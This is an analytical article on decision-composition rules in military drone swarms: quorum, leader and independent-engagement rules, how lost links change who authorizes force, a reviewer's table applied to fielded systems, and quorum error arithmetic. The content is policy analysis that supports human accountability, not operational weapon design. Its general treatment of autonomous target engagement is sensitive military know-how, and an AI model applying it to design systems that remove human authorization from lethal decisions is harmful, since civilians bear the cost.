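# How military drone swarms combine decisions, and where human judgment sits in each mode of operation

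## What a decision-composition rule is

A drone swarm is a set of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another and that people command as a group, without steering each one. Armed forces want swarms because many small craft can search a wide area, carry on after losses and converge on a defended site from several sides. Each craft uses its own sensors to identify what is in front of it, and the findings will sometimes conflict. A decision-composition rule, or composition rule, is the rule for turning those findings into one group action. Engineers and commanders choose the rule, and their choice determines whether and when a person judges a particular use of force.

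Suppose five drones circle above a road with their cameras on the same truck. Software on three of them classifies the truck as military, and software on the other two does not. If the rule requires all five to agree, the drones do not attack. If it requires only three, they attack. If one drone leads and the others follow, they attack only if the leader is one of the three. With the same five classifications, the outcome depends on the rule, which someone chose before the flight, possibly years before, and without this road in mind.

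### Determinations, thresholds and modes

Each drone's finding about the truck is a determination. Classification software usually produces a confidence score rather than a plain yes or no. A score at or above a set threshold counts as yes, and a lower score counts as no. Suppose the five scores are 0.93, 0.88, 0.84, 0.71 and 0.55, and that under a leader rule the drone with 0.71 leads. The table gives the outcome for four possible thresholds.

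| Composition rule | Threshold 0.90 (one yes) | Threshold 0.80 (three yes) | Threshold 0.70 (four yes) | Threshold 0.50 (five yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | No attack | No attack | No attack | Attack |
| At least three must agree | No attack | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| The leader's determination counts | No attack | No attack | Attack | Attack |
| Each drone acts on its own determination | One drone attacks | Three attack | Four attack | Five attack |

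How strict a rule is depends on its score threshold as well as on how many members must agree. A swarm that requires unanimity at a threshold of 0.50 can attack a truck that it would leave alone if it required a bare majority at 0.90, so a reviewer who knows only that "all members must agree" cannot tell how strict the rule is. A score of 0.80 does not necessarily mean that the software is right four times in five, and the group's error rate depends on how often its members make the same mistake at the same time.

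The rule can also change in flight. A mode of operation is a distinct state of the swarm, such as link intact, link lost or leader lost, with its own rule. Suppose the five drones use a threshold of 0.80 and the rule requires agreement among all members *in contact with one another*. With all five in contact, they do not attack. Jamming then cuts off the two drones with the lowest scores. The remaining three agree and attack, even though the truck, the scores and the wording of the rule are unchanged.

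A large formation of drones does not necessarily have a decision-composition rule. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) note in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, that there is no agreed definition of a swarm. Their working definition requires robots to coordinate their actions towards a shared goal and depends little on size, on which experts disagree. Some accept two vehicles as a swarm, while others require at least forty. Intel's light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics used 1,218 drones, but an external computer commanded each of them, so they had no findings to combine and therefore no composition rule.

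### Permission, assignment and success

A decision-composition rule includes an authorization rule, which determines whether the group uses force at all, and an allocation rule, which determines which member acts against which target. A success criterion is a standard that planners apply to the mission as a whole, for example that it has succeeded if four of ten drones get through, and is not part of the composition rule. People who describe how a swarm "decides" often confuse these three things.

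Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give an example in which permission to attack is separate from the assignment of units. A human operator decides which target to attack and authorizes the swarm as a whole to engage it. The swarm's software then selects which units should carry out the attack, based on factors such as proximity and payload. A system could just as easily be built the other way around, with software deciding that a truck qualifies as a target and an operator picking the drone to send.

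Swarm engineers make a similar distinction. Valentini (2019), in *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole?*, separates consensus achievement, where the members must settle on a single choice, from task allocation, where they divide themselves among jobs. This only partly matches the distinction between authorization and allocation, since a swarm can reach consensus about a route or a search area without deciding anything about force. But it helps in reading technical documents, because a manufacturer may truthfully describe a swarm as "consensus-based" when its members negotiate only who flies where. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that one swarm can use consensus for sharing data and a leader for choosing its route, so a single label for the whole system will usually mislead.

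Like permission, allocation matters legally. If the nearest drone carries a larger warhead than the next nearest, the choice between them changes the danger to anyone standing beside the truck.

The success criterion causes a different confusion because it can be worded almost exactly like an authorization rule. "Three of five must agree" is an authorization rule, which applies before an attack and can prevent it. "Three of five must arrive" is a success criterion, which the planner uses to decide how many drones to launch and the analyst uses later to judge the result. A mission can meet its success criterion whether a person approved every strike or nobody approved any.

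### Scharre's four command models

The list of swarm command models that later writers often build on comes from Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, written when he directed a programme on future warfare at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It runs from the most centralized to the least:

- Centralized control: members feed information to a central planner, which tasks each of them individually.
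- Hierarchical control: "squad" level agents control the individual members, higher-level controllers direct the squads, and so on upwards.
- Coordination by consensus: members communicate with one another and converge on a solution through voting or auctions.
- Emergent coordination: order arises as each member reacts to the others, much as it does in a flock of birds.

Scharre argues that no model is best on every measure. He uses "speed" in two senses, so a request for "a fast swarm" is ambiguous. A central or hierarchical planner can reach a good overall plan sooner, since a fully decentralized group may need several rounds of adjustment to get there. But a decentralized group reacts sooner to nearby events, because its members don't have to report to a planner and wait for instructions.

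Decentralized swarms are more robust than centrally controlled ones. Centralized control needs enough bandwidth to carry data to the controller and instructions back, and a detailed plan can fail when the battlefield changes. A swarm without a central controller has no single point through which an enemy could cripple or hijack all of it, though individual members remain vulnerable. If members coordinate only by observing one another, they exchange no signals for an enemy to jam. But decentralized swarms are less predictable, because when each member reacts to its surroundings, people cannot necessarily foresee the group's specific actions, even if they wrote all of the members' instructions.

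Five years later, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compared four control architectures, similar to Scharre's models, on resilience, predictability, the operator's influence over behaviour, speed and technological sophistication. They too found that none was best on every criterion. They present their ranking as relative, and it rests on published literature, 21 interviews and a focus group of 15 experts. There were no operational military swarms to measure at the time. In their example, resilience and speed may matter most in a mass attack meant to overwhelm air defences, whereas against soft targets a commander may care more about predicting what the swarm will do.

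Neither comparison settles who gives permission to attack. Scharre's models describe how members coordinate, and he says explicitly that a swarm can use different models for different types of decision or switch between them during an operation. He also imagines several people sharing the work, with one watching the health of the vehicles, another setting goals, and a third approving high-risk actions such as the use of force. A flock-like swarm could therefore hold its fire until an officer approves each target, while a strictly centralized swarm could attack without anyone's approval if the central planner is a machine. Knowing that a swarm is "decentralized" helps in judging its vulnerability to jamming but reveals almost nothing about the role of human judgment.

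### Oktenli's three patterns

A more recent classification, in Burak Oktenli's *Whose Decision Was It?* (Lieber Institute, July 2026), starts from accountability. Oktenli, who works on the governance of autonomous systems, describes three patterns for putting a swarm together and ties each to the war in Ukraine. His central claim is that how a swarm composes its decisions is a design choice, and that this choice determines where investigators can later locate responsibility. The claim is sound, but the patterns need some work before a reviewer can use them.

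One pattern is a small group of drones that engages only when each member's own targeting threshold is met. Oktenli associates it with Ukrainian small-unit teams early in the war and considers it the easiest to hold to account. The wording could mean unanimity, where no drone attacks until every drone has reached its threshold, and his remark that authority rests at the "lowest common denominator" supports this reading. It could also mean that each drone decides for itself and attacks once its own threshold is met. With the five drones above the truck and a threshold of 0.80, unanimity produces no attacks and separate decisions produce three.

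Oktenli finds this pattern easy to trace because "the human confirmations are explicit and recorded". A pilot who looks at a video feed and presses a button provides such a confirmation, but a score that passes a threshold in software does not. If the drones only compared scores, the record contains a series of machine determinations. The accountability he describes comes from the pilots, and it would be lost if software replaced them, even if the pattern stayed the same.

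Another of Oktenli's patterns is a large, distributed operation that succeeds when enough of its members reach their targets. Planners can use this criterion to work out how many losses the operation can bear, but it doesn't determine who authorizes an attack. In his opening example, Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine launched roughly 100 small drones at Russian airbases across several time zones on 1 June 2025, reportedly with an individual pilot for each drone. Planners could judge such an operation by the number of drones that got through, and they could judge a fully automatic one the same way. So when Oktenli says that responsibility in this pattern diffuses across the whole package, the diffusion must come from the software that takes over coordination, and perhaps authorization, rather than from the success criterion. To turn the pattern into an authorization rule, a designer would have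 to add a requirement, such as that at least a given number of members make a yes determination before any of them attacks.

In the remaining pattern, one lead element coordinates and the rest follow. Oktenli says that analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, have often described Russian long-range strike packages this way. Concentrating the decision in one element makes it easier, in principle, to establish who is responsible, but if an enemy deceives the leader, the error passes to every follower. "Coordinates" can also mean several things here. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli observe that designers often use leader-follower methods simply to keep a formation together. A lead drone that sets the course need not be the one that authorizes the strike.

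The three patterns are better read as types of system a designer might build than as a record of what armies have fielded or who decided what in Ukraine. Oktenli gives each pattern a paragraph and relies on other institutions for the Ukrainian and Russian examples. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande report that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission still takes three to six people for a single first-person-view drone, including a commander who decides whether to engage. They also write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, though Russia has come closest with the V2U, which they describe as fully autonomous.

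### The legal duties behind the rule

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places three duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks. Oktenli notes that these duties apply equally to a commander who uses a swarm and one who orders an artillery strike.

*Distinction* means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precaution* means taking constant care to spare civilians. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

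The drones' determination that a target is a "military vehicle" covers only a small part of these duties. It only partly answers the question of distinction, since an army ambulance is also a military vehicle and the law protects it as long as it does medical work. It does not address proportionality, because even five confident determinations about the truck contain no information about the bus behind it. Raising the required number of agreeing drones from three to five increases confidence only in the one thing their software measures. Somebody has to make the proportionality judgment, either on the spot or in advance through mission parameters, the limits that people set before launch on target types, area, duration and number of engagements. The duty to call off an attack means little in practice unless a person, or a mechanism that people have provided, can detect a change in circumstances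 and stop the drones in time.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate usually describes the human role in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a weapon finds, selects and engages a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches the terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop to the categories in US policy. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can select and engage targets while an operator monitors it and can halt the engagement. With the human *out of* the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further operator intervention.

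The terms overlap even for a single weapon. The US directive's formal definition of an autonomous weapon system, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes supervised systems whose operators can override them. Under this definition, on-the-loop weapons are a subset of autonomous ones. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* went further and classed a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was nominally on the loop but supervised it so little that it was effectively an out-of-the-loop weapon.

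The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" cause more problems when applied to a group of machines. An operator who selects a convoy as a "specific target group" is in the loop by the US definition, even if nobody has looked at the particular truck that the drones attack. An operator who can veto engagements is on the loop whether there is one engagement a minute or forty at once, though with forty the veto may be worth very little. The terms also don't specify which function the person controls. "In the loop" could loosely describe both someone who approves the target and leaves allocation to the swarm and someone who assigns drones to targets that software chose, although their roles are different.

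It is unclear what the loop encloses. The Australian Army Research Centre raises the question of whether a swarm is one agent made of many systems or many independent agents whose local goals add up to a broader one. A single approval might cover everything the swarm does if it is one agent, but if it is many, each member arguably needs its own. Bondar and Mande similarly object that people still read current definitions with the individual drone or munition in mind, even though the software that commands the drones may select the target.

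Many designs lie between asking a person every time and never asking. *The calm before the swarm*, an unsigned primer on swarming technology, describes the options for a designer who wants direct control over some action: the swarm can seek permission for each instance, people can authorize the action beforehand subject to criteria, or the design can fall somewhere in between. People who authorize an action beforehand still exercise judgment, but about a class of targets in an area over a period of time. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a group of 103 very small drones that choose their own paths in flight, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. They had to learn to specify a box of airspace instead. Even a good box leaves open what the drones will meet inside it.

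A usable description for the truck on the road would be that, while the link holds, an operator sees the images and approves or refuses each attack, and software picks the drone. If the link fails, three yes determinations out of five at a threshold of 0.80 are enough for an attack, within an area and a time limit that a named commander set before launch. Nobody has judged the truck in this second mode, so "human in the loop" would be an accurate label for the swarm at take-off but not after the link fails.

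## Finding out which rule a swarm uses in each mode

The two-mode description of the five drones above the truck still omits who can call the drones off after the link fails, and what they do if the link works but the operator doesn't reply. A reviewer can find such gaps by filling in a table with a row for every mode of operation and a column for every function that a person or a machine performs in an attack.

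### Drawing up the table

A manufacturer's account of normal operation fills one row of the table. To find the other rows, the reviewer lists what normal operation depends on and asks what the swarm does without each item. The list might include the operator's link, the links between drones, the leader if there is one, and a minimum number of survivors. Failures can also coincide, since a jammer may well break several links at once. Four things that can each work or fail give 16 combinations. Combinations that lead to the same rule can share a row, but only after the reviewer has asked about all 16. A person picks some modes, for instance by switching the swarm from "ask first" to "attack vehicles of this type in this area". These modes need rows too, with a note of who may make the switch.

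The columns cover five functions. *Identify* means to find that the truck is a military vehicle. *Select* means to choose it as a target, rather than some other vehicle or none. *Allocate* means to pick the drone, *engage* means to commit that drone to the attack, and *abort* means to call the attack off. One person may perform several of these with one joystick movement, but software can take over any of them separately, so each has its own column.

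Each cell should state who or what makes the choice and what information the choice is based on. The word "operator" alone doesn't distinguish someone who watches live video of the truck from someone who sees a map symbol labelled "military vehicle, 0.84" and presses a key. The second operator has approved the software's determination with no independent way to check it.

The last column records what happens if the operator doesn't answer. Suppose the software gives an operator twenty seconds to object to an attack. If silence counts as refusal, a jammer can prevent the attack. If it counts as consent, the attack goes ahead even when the operator's link is jammed or the operator is busy with another drone. A swarm also takes time to detect that it has lost its link, and the reviewer should ask which rule applies until it does.

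| Mode | Identifies | Selects | Allocates | Engages | Aborts | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link intact | | | | | | |
| Operator's link lost | | | | | | |
| Links between members lost | | | | | | |
| Leader lost | | | | | | |
| Too few members left | | | | | | |
| Any mode a person can choose | | | | | | |

An outsider may be unable to fill a cell only because the answer is secret. It is more serious if the manufacturer can't fill it either, because then nobody has deliberately chosen what the swarm will do in that situation.

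### Operation Spider's Web

Ukraine's strike on Russian airbases on 1 June 2025 needs at least two rows. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that day that the operation had used 117 drones "with a corresponding number of drone operators". According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*, the agency's best operators gathered at a combat control point to carry out the plan. Kateryna Bondar writes in CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* that the pilots steered by live video over Russian mobile phone networks, and that ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, kept each drone stable while it waited for delayed commands.

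According to these accounts, a pilot decided on each attack. There is no published evidence that the drones compared findings, so in this mode they had no composition rule. People coordinated the drones, and the operation was a mass launch of separately piloted aircraft rather than a swarm.

Sources differ on the row for a lost link. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) quotes the security service as saying that some drones lost signal and went on "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", after which the warhead activated automatically at "a specifically designated target". Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says only that the autopilot kept drones on their paths when pilots temporarily lost signal. That would be a navigation aid, and the attack could still have depended on the pilot. Bondar thinks image recognition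 probably helped the pilots aim at weak points on the bombers, but she knows of no public confirmation that any drone carried out an AI-assisted autonomous strike.

The security service is therefore the only source for the stronger version, and it had a strong incentive to impress. It also said the attack destroyed 41 aircraft. Janes, using video and satellite images, assessed that the attack destroyed 12 and damaged two, with eight more possibly damaged.

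If the service's statement is accurate, the human judgment in this mode came before launch, and nobody judged the target at the moment of attack. How good that judgment was depends on what "designated" means, and the published wording fits two readings. The planner may have judged a particular aircraft, by picking out one bomber on one parking stand from a recent image, or only a class of objects, by loading the outline of a bomber type into the software and leaving the drone to find a match.

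### Swarmer's groups of three

Drones running software from the company Swarmer come closer to being a swarm. *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal report published in To Vima in September 2025, quotes a Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software more than a hundred times. He typically flew three drones, others had flown as many as eight, and Swarmer had tested 25. Three people ran a mission that would otherwise have taken nine.

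In a common operation, one reconnaissance drone and two small bombers attack a Russian trench. The reconnaissance drone maps the route, and the drones decide among themselves which bomber releases its bombs and when. Software does the allocating, so the "allocates" cell is easy to fill. It is much less clear whether a person judges the particular trench. In the officer's account, the operator gives the drones a zone to search and "the command to engage when it is spotted", where "it" is an enemy position. The operator could give that command after seeing the position, or could equally give it before anyone has seen anything, as a standing order that takes effect once the software finds something.

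Other accounts don't settle the matter:

- Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) has the operator set the search area and order the attack "once the target is located", which is ambiguous in the same way. It then has the reconnaissance drone identify the target after the drones "take over", which favours the standing order.
- *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of the Journal's reporting published by DeepLearning.AI, has the operator order strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video, which favours an order given after the event.
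- Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe an operator who assesses what the drones have collected, confirms the target and makes the final decision. They develop Swarmer's systems, so they know them well and also have an interest in this answer.

On balance, the evidence suggests that a person confirms the target, at least as the company intends the product to work. But software that can wait for a confirmation can often also run on a standing order, and the two modes would be separate rows. A reviewer would need to know whether the standing-order mode exists and who can switch it on.

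Press coverage mostly overlooks the limits on the operator's ability to abort a mission. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that the operator can transmit to the drones only once a minute, a restriction meant to make enemy interference harder, so an order to stop may be delayed by most of a minute. The drones also keep attacking until they recognize that the target has been destroyed, so one human order can cover several weapon releases, and software decides when the attack is over. The law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A person watching the video might notice them, but no published account indicates that the software looks for them.

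### Pasika

Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, makes Pasika ("apiary"), a system that leaves more to the operator. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 Economist article in The Straits Times, describes drones that fly themselves to a set area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until they are told to strike targets the operator has identified. The company's founders insist in Hambling (2025), *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders*, that it is not an autonomous swarm. The operator can switch between the drones' video feeds, take control of any drone and pick the targets. As of November 2025, users were flying small numbers of drones with it, and the company planned to increase this to "dozens".

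In this mode, a person identifies, selects and engages targets, while software flies the drones and keeps them apart. A drone that receives no command keeps circling, and it is unusual for this default to be visible. But the operator can add another manufacturer's guidance unit, which locks on to a chosen target and steers the drone to impact. Whether the operator can still abort after the lock is not public.

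Pasika has at least one other mode. Hambling reports that it lets heavy bomber drones autonomously strike buildings and firing positions located earlier. The operator picks the target in both modes, but in this one the information may be hours old, and the building may have changed hands or filled with civilians since.

### Brimstone

Britain's Brimstone, an anti-armour missile that entered service more than twenty years ago, shows that the problem is older than drones. Slides published by the Precision Strike Association (2006) give a limit of three missiles per salvo and twelve per aircraft. The manufacturer's data sheet, MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018), lists three modes. In one, laser guidance, someone points a laser at the target and the missile homes in on the reflection. Another combines the laser with the missile's own radar for fast-moving targets in cluttered surroundings. The third is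 fire-and-forget against several targets at once, which according to Airforce Technology requires no further input from the operator.

When the targets are out of the aircraft's sight, the crew sets a search area, or "kill box", before firing in fire-and-forget mode, according to the missile-defence project at CSIS. The missile searches that area, compares radar images with its recognition software, and strikes vehicles it finds there. People choose the area, and the missile identifies and selects the targets. If it finds none, it destroys itself, according to Internet-in-a-Box's *Brimstone (missile)*. That source is an encyclopedia entry, so a reviewer would want the manufacturer to confirm the point.

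Al Defaiya's *MBDA’s Brimstone Missile Destroys Multiple Attack Craft* (2013) reports that in a trial on 29 May 2013, one button push launched three missiles in less than a second at five boats, and each missile acquired its own target. According to The Straits Times, missiles in such salvos follow a simple ranking, in which the first takes the highest-priority target, the second takes the next, and so on. This rule needs no vote and perhaps no messages between missiles, so Brimstone barely counts as a swarm. It is still a useful comparison, because an armed force has had for two decades a weapon with which one person can launch several attacks with a single act, on objects that nobody has individually chosen.

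### The British trial of 2026

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defence ministry's research arm, runs Britain's Software Defined Swarms programme. In a September 2026 statement, Dstl describes two competing versions, one from the Saab company BlueBear and one from a consortium led by Applied Intuition. By then, the Army had experimented with eight aircraft for eight weeks. Forces News quotes the armed forces minister as saying the first phase ended in April 2026. In its statement, Dstl mentions reconnaissance and "representative battlefield tasks" but does not say who would authorize force.

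Press reports of a demonstration near Usk, Wales, on 28 April fill part of the gap. According to UNIAN's *Перша країна світу випробувала повністю автономний рій дронів*, two scout drones flew ahead of the group and found mock armoured vehicles, an operator confirmed the attack, and one armed drone carried out a simulated strike while others kept searching. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026) also reports that a human operator gave permission before the strike. A photo caption in Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026) says that humans would decide on any use of lethal force in real operations.

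According to the same Janes report, each of the eight drones had its own human pilot that day, as a safety requirement that the company does not expect to repeat in operations. This matters for the abort column because eight people with one drone each could presumably have stopped any of them quickly. The demonstration therefore provides no evidence about whether a single operator, which is the stated goal, could stop all eight.

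### The table filled in

"Unknown" marks a point that none of the accounts above settles, and "inferred" marks a likely answer that none of them states.

| System and mode | Identifies | Selects | Allocates | Engages | Aborts | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider's Web, link intact | Pilot, perhaps with software's help | Planners and pilot | Unknown | Pilot | Pilot (inferred) | Autopilot flies on |
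| Spider's Web, link lost (security service's account) | Software | People, before launch | Unknown | Warhead activates at the target | Unknown | Attack goes ahead |
| Swarmer, operator in contact | Accounts differ | Accounts differ | Drones | Operator orders, drones time the release | Operator, up to a minute late | Unknown |
| Pasika, live target | Operator, by video | Operator | Operator (inferred) | Operator; guidance unit may finish | Unknown after lock-on | Drones keep circling |
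| Pasika, target located earlier | People, beforehand | People, beforehand | Unknown | Drone, on a planned mission | Unknown | Unknown |
| Brimstone, laser only | Person (inferred) | Person with the laser | Unknown | Aircrew, by launching | Unknown | Unknown |
| Brimstone, fire-and-forget | Missile | Missile, in a preset area | Preset ranking | Aircrew launch, missile strikes | Unknown | Missile asks nothing |
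| British trial, demonstration | Scout drones | Drones propose, operator confirms | Unknown | Operator | Safety pilots (inferred) | Unknown |
| Swarmer, Pasika and British trial, operator's link lost | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The bottom row is the most telling because jamming is a main reason for giving drones autonomy. For three of the five systems, the public cannot find out who or what would decide on force once jamming succeeds. Sine Engineering states that its radios keep working under heavy interference, which would make successful jamming rarer but does not explain how the system operates when it happens.

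### Oktenli's matching against the evidence

Once the table is filled in, the reader can test how Burak Oktenli, in his Lieber Institute article, matches his three patterns to the war.

Oktenli relies on lessons-learned work from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy to link individual thresholds to Ukraine's early small-unit teams, and writes only that the teams operated "close to" the model. The claim that people confirmed individual strikes is well supported, since pilots flew single drones then and mostly still do. The idea that these teams formed a group with a threshold for each member is Oktenli's interpretation. When several pilots each decide about their own drone, their decisions aren't combined into a group decision.

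For the pattern in which enough members must get through, he cites CSIS's documentation of Ukraine's growing use of swarming. Bondar's study of Spider's Web supports part of this. Software took over stabilization and probably some of the aiming, and she expects later systems to combine navigation, targeting and attack. But people at the control point coordinated the drones, and she describes no rule for how many had to arrive. Robert Tollast is more sceptical in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026). He prefers the term "single operator, multi-platform" for what exists today and finds that swarms have not been used on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

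Tollast's view is compatible with Fink and Westlake's report that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Those missions may not all have involved several drones acting together. Tollast also reserves "swarm" for groups that react collectively to new situations, and three drones over a trench hardly do that. Oktenli is probably right about the trend, though the scale remains small.

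The match between the leader pattern and Russian long-range strikes is the weakest. Oktenli attributes it to analysts at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) without quoting any. Tollast, who works there, reports evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones are less efficient than smaller ones because the Russians lack good mission-planning software. That problem concerns planning before launch, and he describes no lead drone. The Russian V2U attack drone does use something like a chain of followers, but it is a different weapon from the long-range packages Oktenli has in mind. Until someone describes a leader and what it decides, a reviewer should treat this match as a hypothesis.

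### Signs of a wrong description

Most wrong descriptions come from a word that is accurate for one cell and that readers then apply to the whole table.

People often use "swarm" to mean simply a large number of drones. The Straits Times reports that on 13 March 2026 Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, and adds that swarms "may have played a role". The number of drones doesn't show whether they coordinated. A reviewer should ask what the drones send to one another and what any of them does differently as a result. If no drone acts differently, the reviewer should examine the individual drones and their pilots instead.

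A more serious mistake is to present control over allocation as authorization of force. A manufacturer might truthfully write that "an operator controls which drones take part in every attack", and a hurried reader will conclude that an operator approves every attack. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, told the Journal, "You set the target and the drones do the rest". If "the target" is a trench that the operator has seen, a person authorizes the attack and software allocates the drones. If it is a zone on a map, the software also chooses whom to attack. The reviewer should ask when a person last saw the particular object and what that person could still have changed at that point.

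The description "human in the loop" may be true of only one mode, as with the five drones above the truck. MBDA's data sheet advertises both fire-and-forget and an operator-in-the-loop capability "to meet restrictive rules of engagement". The same missile on the same aircraft can have both, and a setting determines which applies to a given attack. An answer to whether there is a human in the loop should therefore always name the mode and say what prevents the crew, or a failed link, from switching the weapon to another.

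Some sources make the opposite error and describe the machine as more independent than it was. UNIAN's headline calls a swarm tested by one country "fully autonomous", although an operator confirmed the attack. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) opens with drones "autonomously picking out targets" over the English countryside. The soldier it then quotes describes only a search, in which software divides up a sector, scans it and sends back images, without selecting anything to attack. Such exaggeration makes the missing cells harder to notice, even if it may look harmless to a reviewer worried about too little human control, because a reader who believes the machine does everything has no reason to ask which parts it does.

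### An interpreter between the commander and the swarm

A US programme may soon add a step that the five columns do not capture. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's technology-buying office, joined the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) in announcing a prize challenge worth up to $100 million. *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes the aim as technology that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for whole fleets of vehicles from different makers. Companies had until 25 January to apply. Those selected go through increasingly difficult sprints, and a company that fails one drops out.

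An orchestrator is attractive because it could let a single service member without special training direct a group of drones in plain English, whereas almost every drone now needs at least one trained operator (Breaking Defense, 2026).

In the Defense Innovation Unit's announcement, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the director of the autonomous warfare group, calls the human "the ethical decision maker" and wants that person always to understand clearly what the system is doing and why. But an operator who follows every step of an attack on a screen may still have no say in any of them. The announcement does not specify who approves an engagement or what happens if nobody replies, which is unsurprising in a call for prototypes, so Donovan's phrase is not enough to fill a cell in the table.

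Translating an order into mission parameters is a new source of error. Suppose a commander says, "Stop the vehicles on the north road before dark." Software has to turn this into parameters, including whether "stop" means destroy. If the commander never sees the result, the software has set the limits that were supposed to reflect human judgment. For such a system, the reviewer needs an extra column for who or what translates the order, and should ask whether the commander approves the final parameters before any vehicle acts on them.

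## Rules that count members' findings

When several drones have examined the same truck and no person approves the attack, the swarm needs a way to turn their separate findings into permission. The simplest is a counting rule, which authorizes an attack when at least *k* of the *n* members return a yes determination. The number *k* is the quorum. "Any one of five", "three of five" and "all five" are the same rule with different quorums. The example that follows is invented, because none of the accounts of the systems in the table above describes a counting rule. The arithmetic is standard, and a reviewer can do it in a spreadsheet with two rates from the manufacturer.

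### Calculating the errors

Both rates describe a single member. One is the probability that a drone returns yes for a real military target, and the other is the probability that it returns yes for a civilian object. Let *p* stand for either. If the members err independently of one another, the probability that at least *k* of *n* return yes is

P(at least k yes) = Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n

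where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of *n*. Each term is the probability of exactly *j* yes determinations.

Suppose that each of five drones independently recognizes a real target with probability 0.9 and mistakes a civilian object for a target with probability 0.05. Under a three-of-five rule, the swarm wrongly attacks a civilian object if at least three drones are mistaken. Exactly three can be mistaken in ten ways, each with probability 0.05³ × 0.95², for a total of 0.00113. Adding the much smaller probabilities for four and five brings the probability of a wrongful attack to 0.00116.

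Now let the swarm examine 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military and 990 civilian.

| Quorum | Attacks a real target | Attacks a civilian object | Expected false engagements | Expected targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.99999 | 0.226 | 224 | 0.0001 |
| Two of five | 0.9995 | 0.0226 | 22 | 0.005 |
| Three of five | 0.991 | 0.00116 | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| Four of five | 0.919 | 0.00003 | 0.03 | 0.8 |
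| All five | 0.590 | 0.0000003 | 0.0003 | 4.1 |

Counting is attractive because a three-of-five rule misses fewer targets and makes fewer false attacks than a single drone. But when civilian objects outnumber targets by 99 to 1, even a false-attack rate of about one in 860 means that roughly one attack in ten would be a mistake. Among 1,000 objects, the swarm would attack about 9.9 real targets and 1.1 civilian objects.

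The choice of quorum determines how many more targets the swarm misses for each additional civilian object it spares. Raising the quorum from three to four misses 0.7 more targets and spares 1.1 more civilian objects. Raising it from four to five misses about 110 more targets for each additional civilian object spared. Some commanders might accept the second trade-off and others wouldn't, but the choice should be made by a person with authority over the operation. An engineer may already have made it by leaving a setting at its default.

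### When the drones share a mistake

The table assumes that the drones make mistakes independently of one another. A common-cause error breaks that assumption because several drones are wrong for the same reason, such as a shared model, a shared sensor type or a deceived data source.

Suppose that in a fifth of cases all five drones effectively share one reading, which is wrong as often as a single drone's, and that in the other cases they err independently. The probability of attacking a civilian object is then 0.8 times the figure in the table plus 0.2 × 0.05.

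| Quorum | False engagements, independent errors | False engagements, one reading shared in a fifth of cases | Targets missed in the shared case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 224 | 189 | 0.2 |
| Three of five | 1.1 | 10.8 | 0.3 |
| All five | 0.0003 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

False engagements rise about ninefold under the three-of-five rule and about 32,000-fold under unanimity. They are so rare under unanimity in the first table because all five drones must make a mistake that each makes one time in twenty, which has a probability of 0.05⁵. When the drones share a reading, one mistake misleads all five. The shared cases alone produce 0.2 × 0.05 × 990 = 9.9 false engagements. No quorum or larger swarm can bring the total below that, since fifty drones with one reading are as fallible as five. Shared mistakes would be as rare as independent ones under unanimity only if the drones shared a reading in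 about six cases in a million.

The any-one rule is still very poor, but it improves a little when the five drones share a reading, because they then have one chance to be wrong instead of five.

In this example, requiring unanimity is hard to defend. Compared with requiring three of five members to agree, it prevents fewer than one false engagement but misses three more real targets.

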